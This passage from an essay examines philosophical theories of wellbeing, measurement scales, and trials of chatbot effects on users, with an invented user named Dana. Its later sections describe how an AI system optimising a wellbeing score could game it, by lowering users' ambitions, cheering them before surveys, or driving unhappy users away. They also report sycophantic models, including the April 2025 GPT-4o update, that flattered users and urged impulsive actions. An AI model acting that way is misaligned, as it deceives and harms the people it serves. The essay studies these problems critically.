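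The theories disagree in the other two columns. They usually agree because the things they value tend to occur together. For most of history, someone who wanted to feel loved had to find people who loved her, and someone who wanted to feel accomplished generally had to accomplish something. Pleasure was therefore decent evidence of friendship and achievement, and a list theorist could use it as readily as a hedonist. Even without anything as elaborate as Nozick's tank, an assistant that is warm, tireless and available at midnight can already supply some of the feeling of friendship without the friend.

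Fulfilled desires can likewise diverge from the other measures of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute describes a problem that Michael Plant calls "automaximisation". If a person's life goes well when it meets her overall desires for it, she can make it go as well as possible by adopting desires that are trivially easy to fulfil, such as the desire to have hair. Few people would manage this deliberately, but an AI system scored on fulfilled desires might find it easier to lower Dana's ambitions than to help her achieve them. A desire theorist then has to say whether desires the system created count. Heathwood accepts that a drug which gave someone a new city, new friends and a new career, together with the desire for all of them, could make her life better for her, though he would not take it himself. Most list theorists would also consider what she had lost.

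Heathwood also remarks that since the main theories agree about most actual people, philosophers often have to test them on cases that don't occur in the actual world. Optimisation could make some of those cases common. A system that searches for the easiest way to raise its score will tend to find pleasant states that have no basis in the person's life, or desires that take very little to satisfy, because these are easier to produce than a finished painting or a close friendship. Practical agreement between the theories is therefore a good basis for a list of things that an assistant should not do to people, but not for a quantity to maximise, because a capable system would push Dana's life towards the cases on which the theories disagree.

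## In what sense benefit differs from person to person

An assistant that suited Dana perfectly would suit some other people badly. Ravi, another invented user, works on Dana's ward and, like her, wants to leave nursing to paint. Dana is cautious, worries a lot and likes encouragement. Ravi enjoys risk, gets bored quickly and finds encouragement irritating. Nearly everyone thinks an assistant should talk to the two of them differently, and a company that promises "personalised benefit" may mean only that. But the phrase can also cover much stronger claims, which require a system to know much more.

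### Means, goods and standards

The most modest claim, *personal means*, is that the good is the same for everyone and only the route to it differs. Suppose that developing a talent is good for both Dana and Ravi. Dana may get there through small steps and a kind word about each sketch, while Ravi needs a deadline and a harsh critic. A system therefore has to know how each of them responds to what it does, as good teachers know this about their pupils. The developer can still write a single definition of wellbeing for everyone.

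A stronger claim is that people have *personal goods*. One theory of wellbeing holds for all, but it makes different things good for different people. If a desire theory is true and Ravi wants above all to exhibit abroad, then exhibiting abroad is good for him in itself. It does nothing for Dana, who wants a quiet studio and a steady wage. The system now has to know what each of them wants, as well as how to help them get it. (A hedonist would call this a difference of means, because for a hedonist the studio and the exhibition are only two sources of pleasure.)

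The strongest claim is that there is a *personal standard*, meaning that the account of wellbeing itself differs by person or context, or is the user's to choose. Dana's life might go well to the extent that it is pleasant, and Ravi's to the extent that he achieves something, even if he is miserable throughout. A system would have to know which account applies to whom, and why, before it could help either of them. Closer observation wouldn't settle this, because it might show that Ravi is productive and miserable but not whether he is doing well.

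In symbols, let a be what the assistant does, p the person, and x how that person's life turns out. The three claims are then:

- Personal means: benefit is W(x), where x = fₚ(a), so the same action leads to different lives for different people.
- Personal goods: benefit is W(x, p), so the same life can be better for one person than for another.
- Personal standard: benefit is Wₚ(x), so each person has a separate W.

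Anyone can rewrite a collection of separate standards as one function of x and p, so the notation doesn't distinguish personal goods from such a collection. Personal goods differ in that the theory gives the same kind of reason in every case. A desire theorist explains both Dana's good and Ravi's good by what they want. "Pleasure for Dana, achievement for Ravi" offers no common reason. Adding one, for instance that each of them wants to live by that standard, would turn the view into a desire theory.

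### From disagreement to separate objectives

People often arrive at personal standards by way of disagreement. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, describe wellbeing as a highly contested term and also call the human good "a relative concept" that depends on time and place. They want designers to be open about the values they build in, which is good advice whether or not the good is relative. Someone who wanted to go further, and give every user a separate objective, would need an argument like this:

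1. People disagree about what makes a life go well.
2. If people disagree about this, no single account of wellbeing is true of everyone.
3. If no single account is true of everyone, the account that is true of each person is the one that he or she accepts.
4. An assistant's objective should be the account that is true of the person it serves.
5. So people who accept different accounts need different objectives.

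People disagree less than it seems about what makes a life good. When Dana praises a quiet life and Ravi praises an adventurous one, each may be right about themselves, and a desire theorist can agree with both.

The step from disagreement to variation is the weakest. Usually, when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Fletcher (2019) points out in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse* that disputes about economic growth don't tempt us to think the term has several meanings. If a hedonist and a list theorist were each describing only their own good, they would not be disagreeing. Perhaps a dispute that survived all the evidence and careful thought would suggest that there was no fact to find, but then no account would be true of Dana, including her own.

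Even if the true account of wellbeing varied from person to person, it need not vary with the account each person accepts. It might depend on age or mental capacity instead, and a baby accepts no account at all. A philosophical blog post, *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009), adds that even someone who defines welfare by people's preferences must accept that people can have false beliefs about welfare, since some people believe rival theories.

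The fourth premise is more plausible, but it doesn't lead to separate standards without the others. "Fulfil this user's desires about her own life" is a single objective that would have an assistant do different things for Dana and Ravi. One could also argue that people are entitled to choose the standard an assistant uses for them, whatever the truth about wellbeing. Disagreement supports that argument much better, but it is an argument about authority.

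A single theory can also allow the same thing to benefit someone on one occasion and not on another. Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, imagines two people who have led identical lives of solitary misery. Shortly before they die, a well-meaning person leaves one of them a note that reads "Gorillas cannot swim". The recipient had no wish to know this and gets no pleasure from it. A theorist who thinks knowledge always benefits people must say that he dies better off than the other, which is hard to believe.

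Fletcher's solution is to ask separately which things can benefit a person and when they do. In a deliberately simple example, only pleasure can benefit anyone, and it fails to do so if it is malicious, comes from doing something base or rests on a false belief. Ravi's delight at a rival's terrible review would then do him no good, while Dana's pleasure in a finished canvas would benefit her, although the same principles apply to both. A developer's list of goods is therefore incomplete unless it states when each one benefits a person.

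### Whether a person's good must appeal to her

The best-known argument that different things are good for different people comes from Peter Railton, who also proposed the fully informed adviser. In 1986 he argued that what is good in itself for a person must connect with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if rational and aware. Philosophers call this the resonance requirement. Railton wrote that denying it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If Ravi could never care about quiet evenings, however well he understood them, they are not good in themselves for him, even if they are for Dana.

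Railton's requirement covers only what is good in itself, so filing a tax return or taking antibiotics can benefit someone without appealing to them. It also concerns what a person would find attractive if rational and aware, so Dana's present indifference to printmaking doesn't show that it wouldn't benefit her.

It also combines several requirements. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, distinguishes the ideas that a person's good must fit her, that she must not be alienated from it, that it must not leave her unmoved, and that she has authority over what it is. He thinks everyone should reject the idea about alienation. His example is John, who is sure that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. If one of John's everyday desires is satisfied, a desire theorist has to say that he has benefited, though John sincerely denies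 it and would deny it even of a whole lifetime of such benefits. Defenders of other theories face the same problem, because someone can always be dogmatically attached to a mistaken theory.

Alwood has more sympathy for the idea that a benefit must engage the person it benefits, but hedonists can accept that too, since pleasure hardly ever fails to engage the person who feels it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, likewise thinks that hedonists should accept a version of Railton's constraint. The constraint therefore gives desire theorists less of an advantage than they have often supposed.

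Others doubt the requirement itself. Sarch's *Internalism about a person's good* argues against the related view that something can be good in itself for you only if you can care about it. Dale Dorsey wants to defend resonance, but says in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?* (2017) that we have surprisingly little reason to believe it, even though virtually everyone finds it plausible.

If Railton is right, we have reason to believe in personal goods but not in personal standards, because his requirement is supposed to hold for everybody. An assistant could still treat a failure to meet that requirement as a warning sign. If Dana has tried an evening class and understands what it offers but feels nothing for it, the class is probably not doing her much good in itself.

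### Whether one theory is true of every subject

Babies and dogs can also do well or badly, and they differ from Dana far more than Ravi does. Eden Lin calls the view that the same theory of wellbeing is true of all of them invariabilism, and its denial variabilism. (Fletcher uses "invariabilism" for a different view, that whatever benefits people in one situation benefits them in every other.) Lin argues in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) that the differences between these subjects do not support variabilism, even though they make it seem natural.

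Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, presents a related argument against theories on which nothing can benefit you unless you have fairly advanced mental abilities, such as the ability to believe that something is good. Lin counts Sumner's theory among these. None of them can be true of newborn babies, who do well or badly before they have any such beliefs. A defender might reply that the theory is true only of people with the relevant abilities, which includes nearly all adults. Lin grants for the sake of argument that a theory can be true of some subjects and not others, and then follows one baby as he grows up:

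- At first a simple theory is true of him, say hedonism. His life is full of pleasure and almost free of pain, so he is doing very well.
- As he matures, he becomes able to value things. From then on, the defender says, only what he values can be good for him.
- For a while he doesn't use this ability. He values nothing, and his life is exactly as pleasant as before.
- His wellbeing has therefore dropped from very high to zero at best, only because he gained an ability.

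Lin finds this incredible and concludes that a simple theory must be true of adults too. A defender could object that children acquire the ability and their first values together, so they never have one without the other. This doesn't help much, because Lin only needs the case to be possible. It is better to keep pleasure as a good for everyone and add further goods, such as knowledge, for those who can have them. Lin's argument allows an adult's life to contain goods that no baby could have.

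The argument is a problem for the idea that only achievement counts towards Ravi's wellbeing. His pleasures presumably counted when he was six months old, so anyone who holds this idea would have to explain when they stopped counting, and why Dana's never did. A difference in temperament seems a poor explanation if even the difference between a baby and an adult doesn't change what counts.

### Contextualism

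The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that what counts as doing well also varies between contexts. Her example is Masha, a heavily pregnant woman who slips on ice. A passer-by asks how she is doing and judges that she is fine, because she isn't in much pain and can get home. A close friend asks the same question and concludes that she is doing badly, because she is depressed and not fulfilling her hopes. A social worker who visits her as a new parent reports that she is doing well, because she has money and people to rely on. In Alexandrova's account, nothing in Masha's life changes between these judgements, and all three are justified.

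Researchers differ in a similar way. Development economists use "wellbeing" for a minimal quality of life, doctors for health-related quality of life, and specialists in child welfare for a child's access to things like schooling, healthcare and parental love. One explanation is that only the friend is talking about wellbeing in the strict sense and everyone else is using the word carelessly. Another is that the word always means the same thing, but different facts make it true that someone is doing well, such as emotional balance for a person with depression and basic medicine for someone in deep poverty. The second explanation resembles the claim about personal goods.

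Alexandrova rejects both explanations in favour of contextualism, the view that the meaning of "wellbeing" changes with the context. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?* she writes that people use different thresholds and consider different goods when judging wellbeing, depending on the circumstances. The general assessment that interests philosophers is then just one context among many. According to a review of her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants "mid-level" theories that fit particular kinds of people, such as toddlers, in particular circumstances.

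*Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* opposes the position that at most one theory of wellbeing is true and that only measures of what that theory describes are valid. If that position were right, a doctor's questionnaire might not measure wellbeing at all, however useful it was to patients. Contextualism avoids this problem, which makes it attractive to scientists.

Fletcher agrees that how well someone must be doing to count as "doing well" depends on context, just as the height needed to count as tall does. A visitor can truthfully tell a patient recovering from a bad accident, "You're doing really well." But Fletcher denies that wellbeing consists of different things in different contexts. In his view, the passer-by is asking about one aspect of Masha's wellbeing, and the social worker is checking on resources that usually lead to it. He compares the social worker to an electrician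 who checks the wiring in a flat and reports that the flat is safe. If someone mentioned another danger to a child, the electrician would admit to having checked only the wiring.

His main evidence is how a conversation between the passer-by and the friend would go. If they meant different things by the word, the friend could reply, "Yes. And Masha is not doing ok," which would be bizarre. A normal friend would say, "No, she isn't," and the passer-by would then explain that he meant only physically. This seems a strong objection to the idea that the meaning changes, but a weaker one to mid-level theories. A paediatrician may still need a separate account of what to look for in toddlers, even if it describes only some aspects of their wellbeing. *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism* (Gavran Miloš, 2026) draws on the capability approach, to which Nussbaum's list belongs,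 in seeking an alternative to both traditional theories and pluralism.

A general-purpose assistant can be the passer-by, the friend and the social worker to the same user. If Dana asks about a sprained wrist, Alexandrova and Fletcher would both want it to attend to her wrist and not her life plans. They differ over cases where different contexts give conflicting answers about how well she is doing. Suppose a sleep app counts eight hours a night as wellbeing, but Dana is happily painting until two in the morning. On Fletcher's view, sleep is at most one part of her wellbeing or a means to it, so the app's score could rise while she became worse off overall. A contextualist can say that she is doing badly by the app's standard and well by her friend's, but has no context-independent standard for deciding between them.

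Contextualism also doesn't imply that each user needs a separate standard. If Dana and Ravi see the same doctor about the same complaint, the same standard applies to both.

### What differs between countries

Surveys can measure how much people's lives and opinions differ, but they can't directly test which account of wellbeing is true. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the largest recent effort, a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. Participants answered two questions on each of six topics: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Each person's flourishing score is the average of their twelve answers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

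Several patterns appeared almost everywhere, but their size varied enormously.

| Difference in average flourishing | Largest gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employed people compared with unemployed | 1.50 (United States) | 0.09 (Kenya) |
| Married people compared with divorced | 0.92 (Israel) | 0.10 (Argentina) |
| Frequent attenders at religious services compared with people who never attend | 2.33 (Hong Kong) | 0.15 (India) |

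The smallest gaps are compatible with no difference. Some patterns reversed between countries. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. People who had suffered abuse in childhood scored lower as adults across the countries with data on this.

These comparisons do not establish causes, and VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating the national averages as rankings. The difference between Indonesia's 8.10 and Japan's 5.89 may partly reflect how people understand the questions and use the scale. If the gaps do reflect causes, they are mostly evidence about personal means, since a job might do much more for someone in Ohio than for someone in Nairobi. They can't show whether the standard differs between countries, because everyone answered the same twelve questions and the researchers built some agreement into the index by deliberately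 starting from common ground between cultures.

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, used the same data to study how the twelve answers are related. For each pair, they estimated how closely the two answers are linked among people who give the same answers to the other ten. Across all countries combined, 51 of the 66 links were positive and statistically significant. But a model that gave each country its own pattern fitted better than one that imposed the same pattern on all. For example, the link between mental health and happiness was 0.36 in Australia, 0.03 in Tanzania and zero in Nigeria. An assistant that judged the rest of a person's wellbeing by their mood would therefore be more accurate in some countries than in others.

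In a smaller study, *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, Burns, Sargent and Crisp (2025) asked 1,044 adults in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and Malaysia to choose the five statements from a list of about twenty that best described flourishing. Even the most popular statements, such as "Feeling calm and peaceful", were chosen by under 40% of participants overall, and there were few differences between the countries. This suggests that views of flourishing vary more within countries than between them, so a separate standard for each country would miss most of the disagreement.

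The result is less striking than it sounds, though, because when people pick five items out of twenty, each item is picked by only 25% of them on average, and someone who leaves out "Having people around who really care about me" may still want this very much. The participants also all knew English and had joined an online survey panel, which may have made the countries look more alike.

Tyler VanderWeele, who leads the flourishing study with Byron Johnson, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships are each "nearly universally desired" and sought for their own sake. His claim fits the evidence fairly well. But people who want all five can still disagree about how much of one to give up for another, and Dana's choice between the hospital and the studio is mostly about that trade-off.

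### What a user believes is good for her

On nearly every theory, Dana can be wrong about what is good for her. A hedonist holds that happiness is good for her even if she cares more about truth, and John's case shows that a desire theorist must allow for mistakes too. The main exception would be a view on which her own judgement makes something good for her. Even on that view, Alwood notes, a person could forget what she had decided and later deny a real benefit.

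A person's beliefs are still evidence of what is good for them, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the beliefs are about. If Dana says that she loves painting late at night, she is in a better position to know than any assistant, so an assistant should normally take her word for it. The same is true of Ravi's belief that exhibiting abroad matters more to him than savings. On several of the main theories, what is good for him depends at least partly on what he wants, and he can report that better than anyone else.

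Beliefs about causes are different. When Dana says that one more reassuring answer will help her decide, she is making a prediction, and she has made the same one on each of the last 30 nights. A system with access to that record has good reason to doubt her prediction. Ravi's conviction that only success matters is a different kind of belief, a theory of wellbeing. He may hold it sincerely and still be wrong, but it tells the assistant something about his aims.

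A system may treat a user's belief about what is good for her as correct when she is well placed to know, nothing specific suggests a mistake, and an error would be easy to undo. It has reason to be cautious if she holds a false belief about money, has a long habit of expecting little, or if there is any sign that the system itself planted the belief.

An assistant can also have good reason to act on a belief it doesn't share. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may choose one that supports their long-term development. A user can authorise either, but that doesn't make the result good for her. If Ravi decides to resign with no savings, the assistant can tell him that it thinks this is a mistake and then help him write the letter. But if its developers record the resignation as a benefit because he asked for it,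 they will train the next version to treat every request as evidence that granting it benefits the user.

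## Whether wellbeing can be measured well enough to optimise

Instead of counting Ravi's resignation as a benefit just because he asked for it, a developer could wait six months and ask him how his life is going. Psychologists have asked such questions for decades, so Anderson and colleagues point out that developers don't have to invent every measure themselves, and name two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. A third method, which samples people's moods during the day, is closer to what a hedonist would want.

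### Three ways of asking

In momentary mood sampling, a phone prompts Dana at random times and she rates how she feels right then. The average of her ratings over a week, multiplied by the length of the week, estimates the hedonist's area under the curve. The timing has to be random because if Dana chose when to report, she might do it mostly after a comforting chat. Asking about the present avoids relying on her memory. Large studies often use a less demanding version, with one rating a day.

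Ed Diener and three colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. *Social capital and life satisfaction*, a study of people with musculoskeletal impairments in Hanoi, reproduces its five statements in full. One is "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life", and another is that the person would change almost nothing if she could live her life over. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for a total between 5 and 35. According to *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older*, a total below 10 indicates extreme dissatisfaction and a total above 30 extreme satisfaction. The scale suits a desire theory that counts global preferences, because Dana compares her life as a whole with what she wants from it, and so could score 27 even during a miserable week.

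PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed as the elements of flourishing. Butler and Kern published the PERMA-Profiler in 2016. It has three questions on each element, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and eight more on health, loneliness, negative emotions and overall happiness. For example, people report how often they lose track of time while doing something they enjoy and how loved they feel.

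This matches an objective list only loosely, because the Profiler records whether Dana feels that people love her, while a list theorist wants to know whether they do. A man who never discovers that his wife and friends are deceiving him would get an excellent score. Researchers can partly fill this gap by also counting events, such as how many people someone met that day.

### What the answers can hide

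Suppose Dana leaves her hospital job for work she values, and her mood improves for three months before drifting back to where it was. People often get used to changes in this way, which psychologists call adaptation. A hedonist would say that the benefit has ended, while a list theorist would say that Dana still has the benefit of work she values and has merely stopped noticing it. A survey of her mood would show an improvement during the first three months but not afterwards. Adaptation can also hide harm. If an assistant gradually replaced Dana's friends and she got used to solitude, her survey answers might show no loss.

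Dana may also still feel better but have changed how she uses the scale. The 7 she gave a decent day as a tired nurse now goes to a better day, because she spends her time with happy painters. Researchers can't distinguish this from adaptation using the ratings alone. They sometimes ask people to rate last year again by today's standards, but this relies on memory, which mood sampling was meant to avoid.

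Comparing people is harder still, since Dana's 6 and Ravi's 6 may describe different amounts of satisfaction. Psychologists check for one version of this problem by testing whether answers to a questionnaire relate to one another in the same way in different groups. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Perceived Digital Well-Being Scale* cites earlier work in Saudi Arabia in which the Satisfaction with Life Scale passed such tests across genders, marital statuses, and students and employees. This is reassuring, but if everyone in one group added a point to each of the scale's five answers out of politeness, the tests could not distinguish the extra points from real satisfaction.

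These problems matter less in a randomised trial. Assigning assistants at random splits generous and harsh raters about evenly between the groups, so the difference between the group averages is still informative. The exception is an assistant that changes how people use the scale, for instance by encouraging them to compare themselves with someone worse off. The problems are more serious for a system that maximises the sum of its users' scores. If Ravi's answers range from 1 to 10 and Dana's only from 5 to 7, the system can gain far more points by attending to Ravi.

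Ordinary random error limits how much a researcher can learn from one person's score. When Icelandic students took the Satisfaction with Life Scale twice, their scores had a correlation of 0.88, which is good for a psychological questionnaire. But if scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, a typical figure, Dana's total would have to move by almost 6 points before a researcher could be fairly confident (at the usual 95% level) that it had changed.

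### How weights decide the result

Even perfect scores on several measures don't settle which outcome is better. Suppose a developer compares two policies for answering Dana's nightly question. One comforts her and the other challenges her, and after some months the developer has accurate scores out of ten for her mood, her life satisfaction and her autonomy. The overall score is a weighted sum:

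S = w₁ × mood + w₂ × life satisfaction + w₃ × autonomy.

| Policy | Mood | Life satisfaction | Autonomy | S with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | S with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Challenging | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

With the first set of weights, the comforting policy scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.6 and wins. With the second set it loses by a wider margin, although nothing about Dana has changed. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, the comforting policy wins when the weight on mood is above 5/11, or about 0.45.

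Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on how the measures are divided. With three equally weighted measures, the challenging policy wins by 6.3 to 5.7. If the developer splits mood into calmness and cheerfulness, each with the same scores that mood had, and weights all four measures equally, mood counts for half of the total and the comforting policy wins by 6.25 to 6.0. The way someone divides up a questionnaire can therefore settle what philosophers would regard as a question about the nature of a good life.

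A developer can avoid choosing weights only when one policy is at least as good as the others on every measure. A third policy that scored 8, 6 and 8 would match or beat both of the others whatever the weights, and such policies are worth looking for first. When no more can be found, someone has to choose the weights or find a way to learn Dana's own.

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues built from 26 existing or newly contributed benchmarks. Each of its 809 metrics describes a behaviour and labels it as good or bad for users. Guiding a student towards her own solution, for example, counts as good. The team ran 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users, or six per metric for each model, and a language model judged whether the behaviour occurred.

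The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting people's learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The gap between the best and worst model was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm but 15.9 for being helpful, so a ranking based on the average of the two scores will mostly reflect differences in avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the rankings shifted with the weighting, the age of the simulated user and the benchmark. They publish the component scores and transcripts alongside the totals, so readers can at least apply their own weights.

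Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the claim that the models behaved as the judge reported, but because the users were simulated, it is not evidence that the behaviour made anyone's life better or worse.

### What studies of real users have found

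The evidence about real people comes from a handful of trials, and the effects in them are small. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of the nine conditions, people discussed their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the model had personal information about the user. The control group talked about their hobbies. Participants answered questions about their wellbeing before the conversation and straight afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

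At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% had followed it. But the personal-problem group showed no lasting gain in wellbeing over the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower on the study's combined measure of wellbeing, and by the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

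Personal information made a slight difference. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who received personalised advice scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those who received general advice. They still did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset some of the harm of dwelling on a problem instead of producing a benefit of its own.

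People who followed the advice reported a larger improvement in wellbeing than people who ignored it. The same was true in the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies, and the difference there was, if anything, bigger. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestion is. Without the control group, a company might have mistaken the first difference for evidence that its advice works.

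The trial covers one conversation with one model, with potentially harmful replies filtered out. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and three weeks is a short time to benefit from career advice. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than nothing. Luettgau and colleagues also used factor analysis to reduce ten questionnaires to a single score. This method gives most weight to the answers that best track the others, without anyone having judged that those answers matter most to a person's life.

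*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day. Those who used it more ended the four weeks lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

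This finding has attracted concern, but the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, and people may well talk to it more when they are lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

After adjustment for time spent, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect and weakens the protection that randomisation gives against confounding. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot, so whether personal topics were good for them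 again depends on how one weights loneliness against dependence.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions in which emotional engagement was rare and concentrated among a small group of users. An average over all users could easily miss a serious effect on that group.

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' accounts for new messages. Most participants used ChatGPT for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

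Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Participants also met more people in person, felt better supported and worked no fewer hours. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an assistant. In a survey of 442 respondents two weeks after the study, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely (by 0.16 standard deviations) and also felt more competent and autonomous. There was no detectable change in their mood or broader psychological wellbeing at either point.

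A developer who measured only mood in this trial would have missed the small negative effect of AI use on loneliness. The trial detected no effect on mood, but it may have missed a small one, because Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness.

The trial has other weaknesses. Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts. About a fifth of those who finished the longer break had used AI during it. Everybody knew which group they were in. All participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may be missing. I think the trial is decent evidence that everyday AI use displaces some human contact, but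 not that people would be better off without it.

### Why a good measure can fail as a target

When people fill in the Satisfaction with Life Scale for a researcher, usually nobody is trying to raise their scores, so high scores come mostly from people who are satisfied with their lives. A system that works to increase the scores can raise them without making people more satisfied. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

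The simplest version needs no clever system. Write the measured score as

m = w + e,

where w is the person's actual wellbeing and e is error. A developer tries many versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest m. The winner will probably have a high w, but also a lucky e. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of its apparent advantage over the average version is error on average. It is still better than average, so mild selection with a decent measure does some good.

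The measure fails more seriously when the system can influence e. An assistant rewarded for Dana's life satisfaction could help her build a life she likes, which is slow and difficult. It could also cheer her up just before the survey, remind her of colleagues who have it worse, or persuade her to want less. It could raise its overall score by being so dull with unhappy users that they leave and never answer the survey. A system that searches widely will tend to find these methods because they are easier. The scale's long record in research is little evidence of how well it would resist them, because the researchers who tested it were not trying to raise people's answers.

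Whether all of these count as cheating depends on the theory of wellbeing. If Dana wants less and now has what she wants, a summative desire theorist may say that she has benefited, while a list theorist may say that she has suffered a loss the scale did not measure. So a developer who has not chosen between the theories cannot say how large e is, even with unlimited data.

People's ratings of advice already diverge from its quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply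 that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight turns.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% better in all three experiments, and were more inclined to return for similar advice. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that people judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI equally objective, perhaps because the sycophantic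 replies often used neutral, academic language. For example, one man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

A system trained on such ratings would learn to give the replies that made people less willing to apologise. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after a reply, not what they later did. They compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. An apology can also be the right thing to do without being good for the person who makes it. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that sycophantic replies get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that sycophancy lowers the user's own wellbeing.

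The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this pattern, and it also involved a problem with how reward signals were weighted. During training, OpenAI combines several of these signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. By the company's account, the update shifted that balance. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they produced a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

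OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

That is an improvement, because some people come to regret advice that they liked at first. It would still miss cases in which the user never learns that the advice was bad. Someone who never apologised to a friend, and whose friend then drifted away, may remain satisfied with the assistant for years. OpenAI's other commitment, to block a release over qualitative concerns even when the ratings look good, seems more useful. Testers who thought the model felt slightly off were judging it by a standard that the training had not optimised. A developer can get similar protection by keeping some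 measures of wellbeing out of training and using them only as checks, though these will also become less reliable if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

### Training on later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues propose three signals that developers could use instead of immediate approval, each harder to collect than the last. The easiest to collect are markers in a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A grader could check, for example, whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider someone else's point of view, or offers sympathy without endorsing her account of events. Graders can look for these markers in every reply, but researchers would have to show that they lead to better lives. Otherwise a model will learn to ask Dana every night how her ward manager might see things, because asking raises its score.

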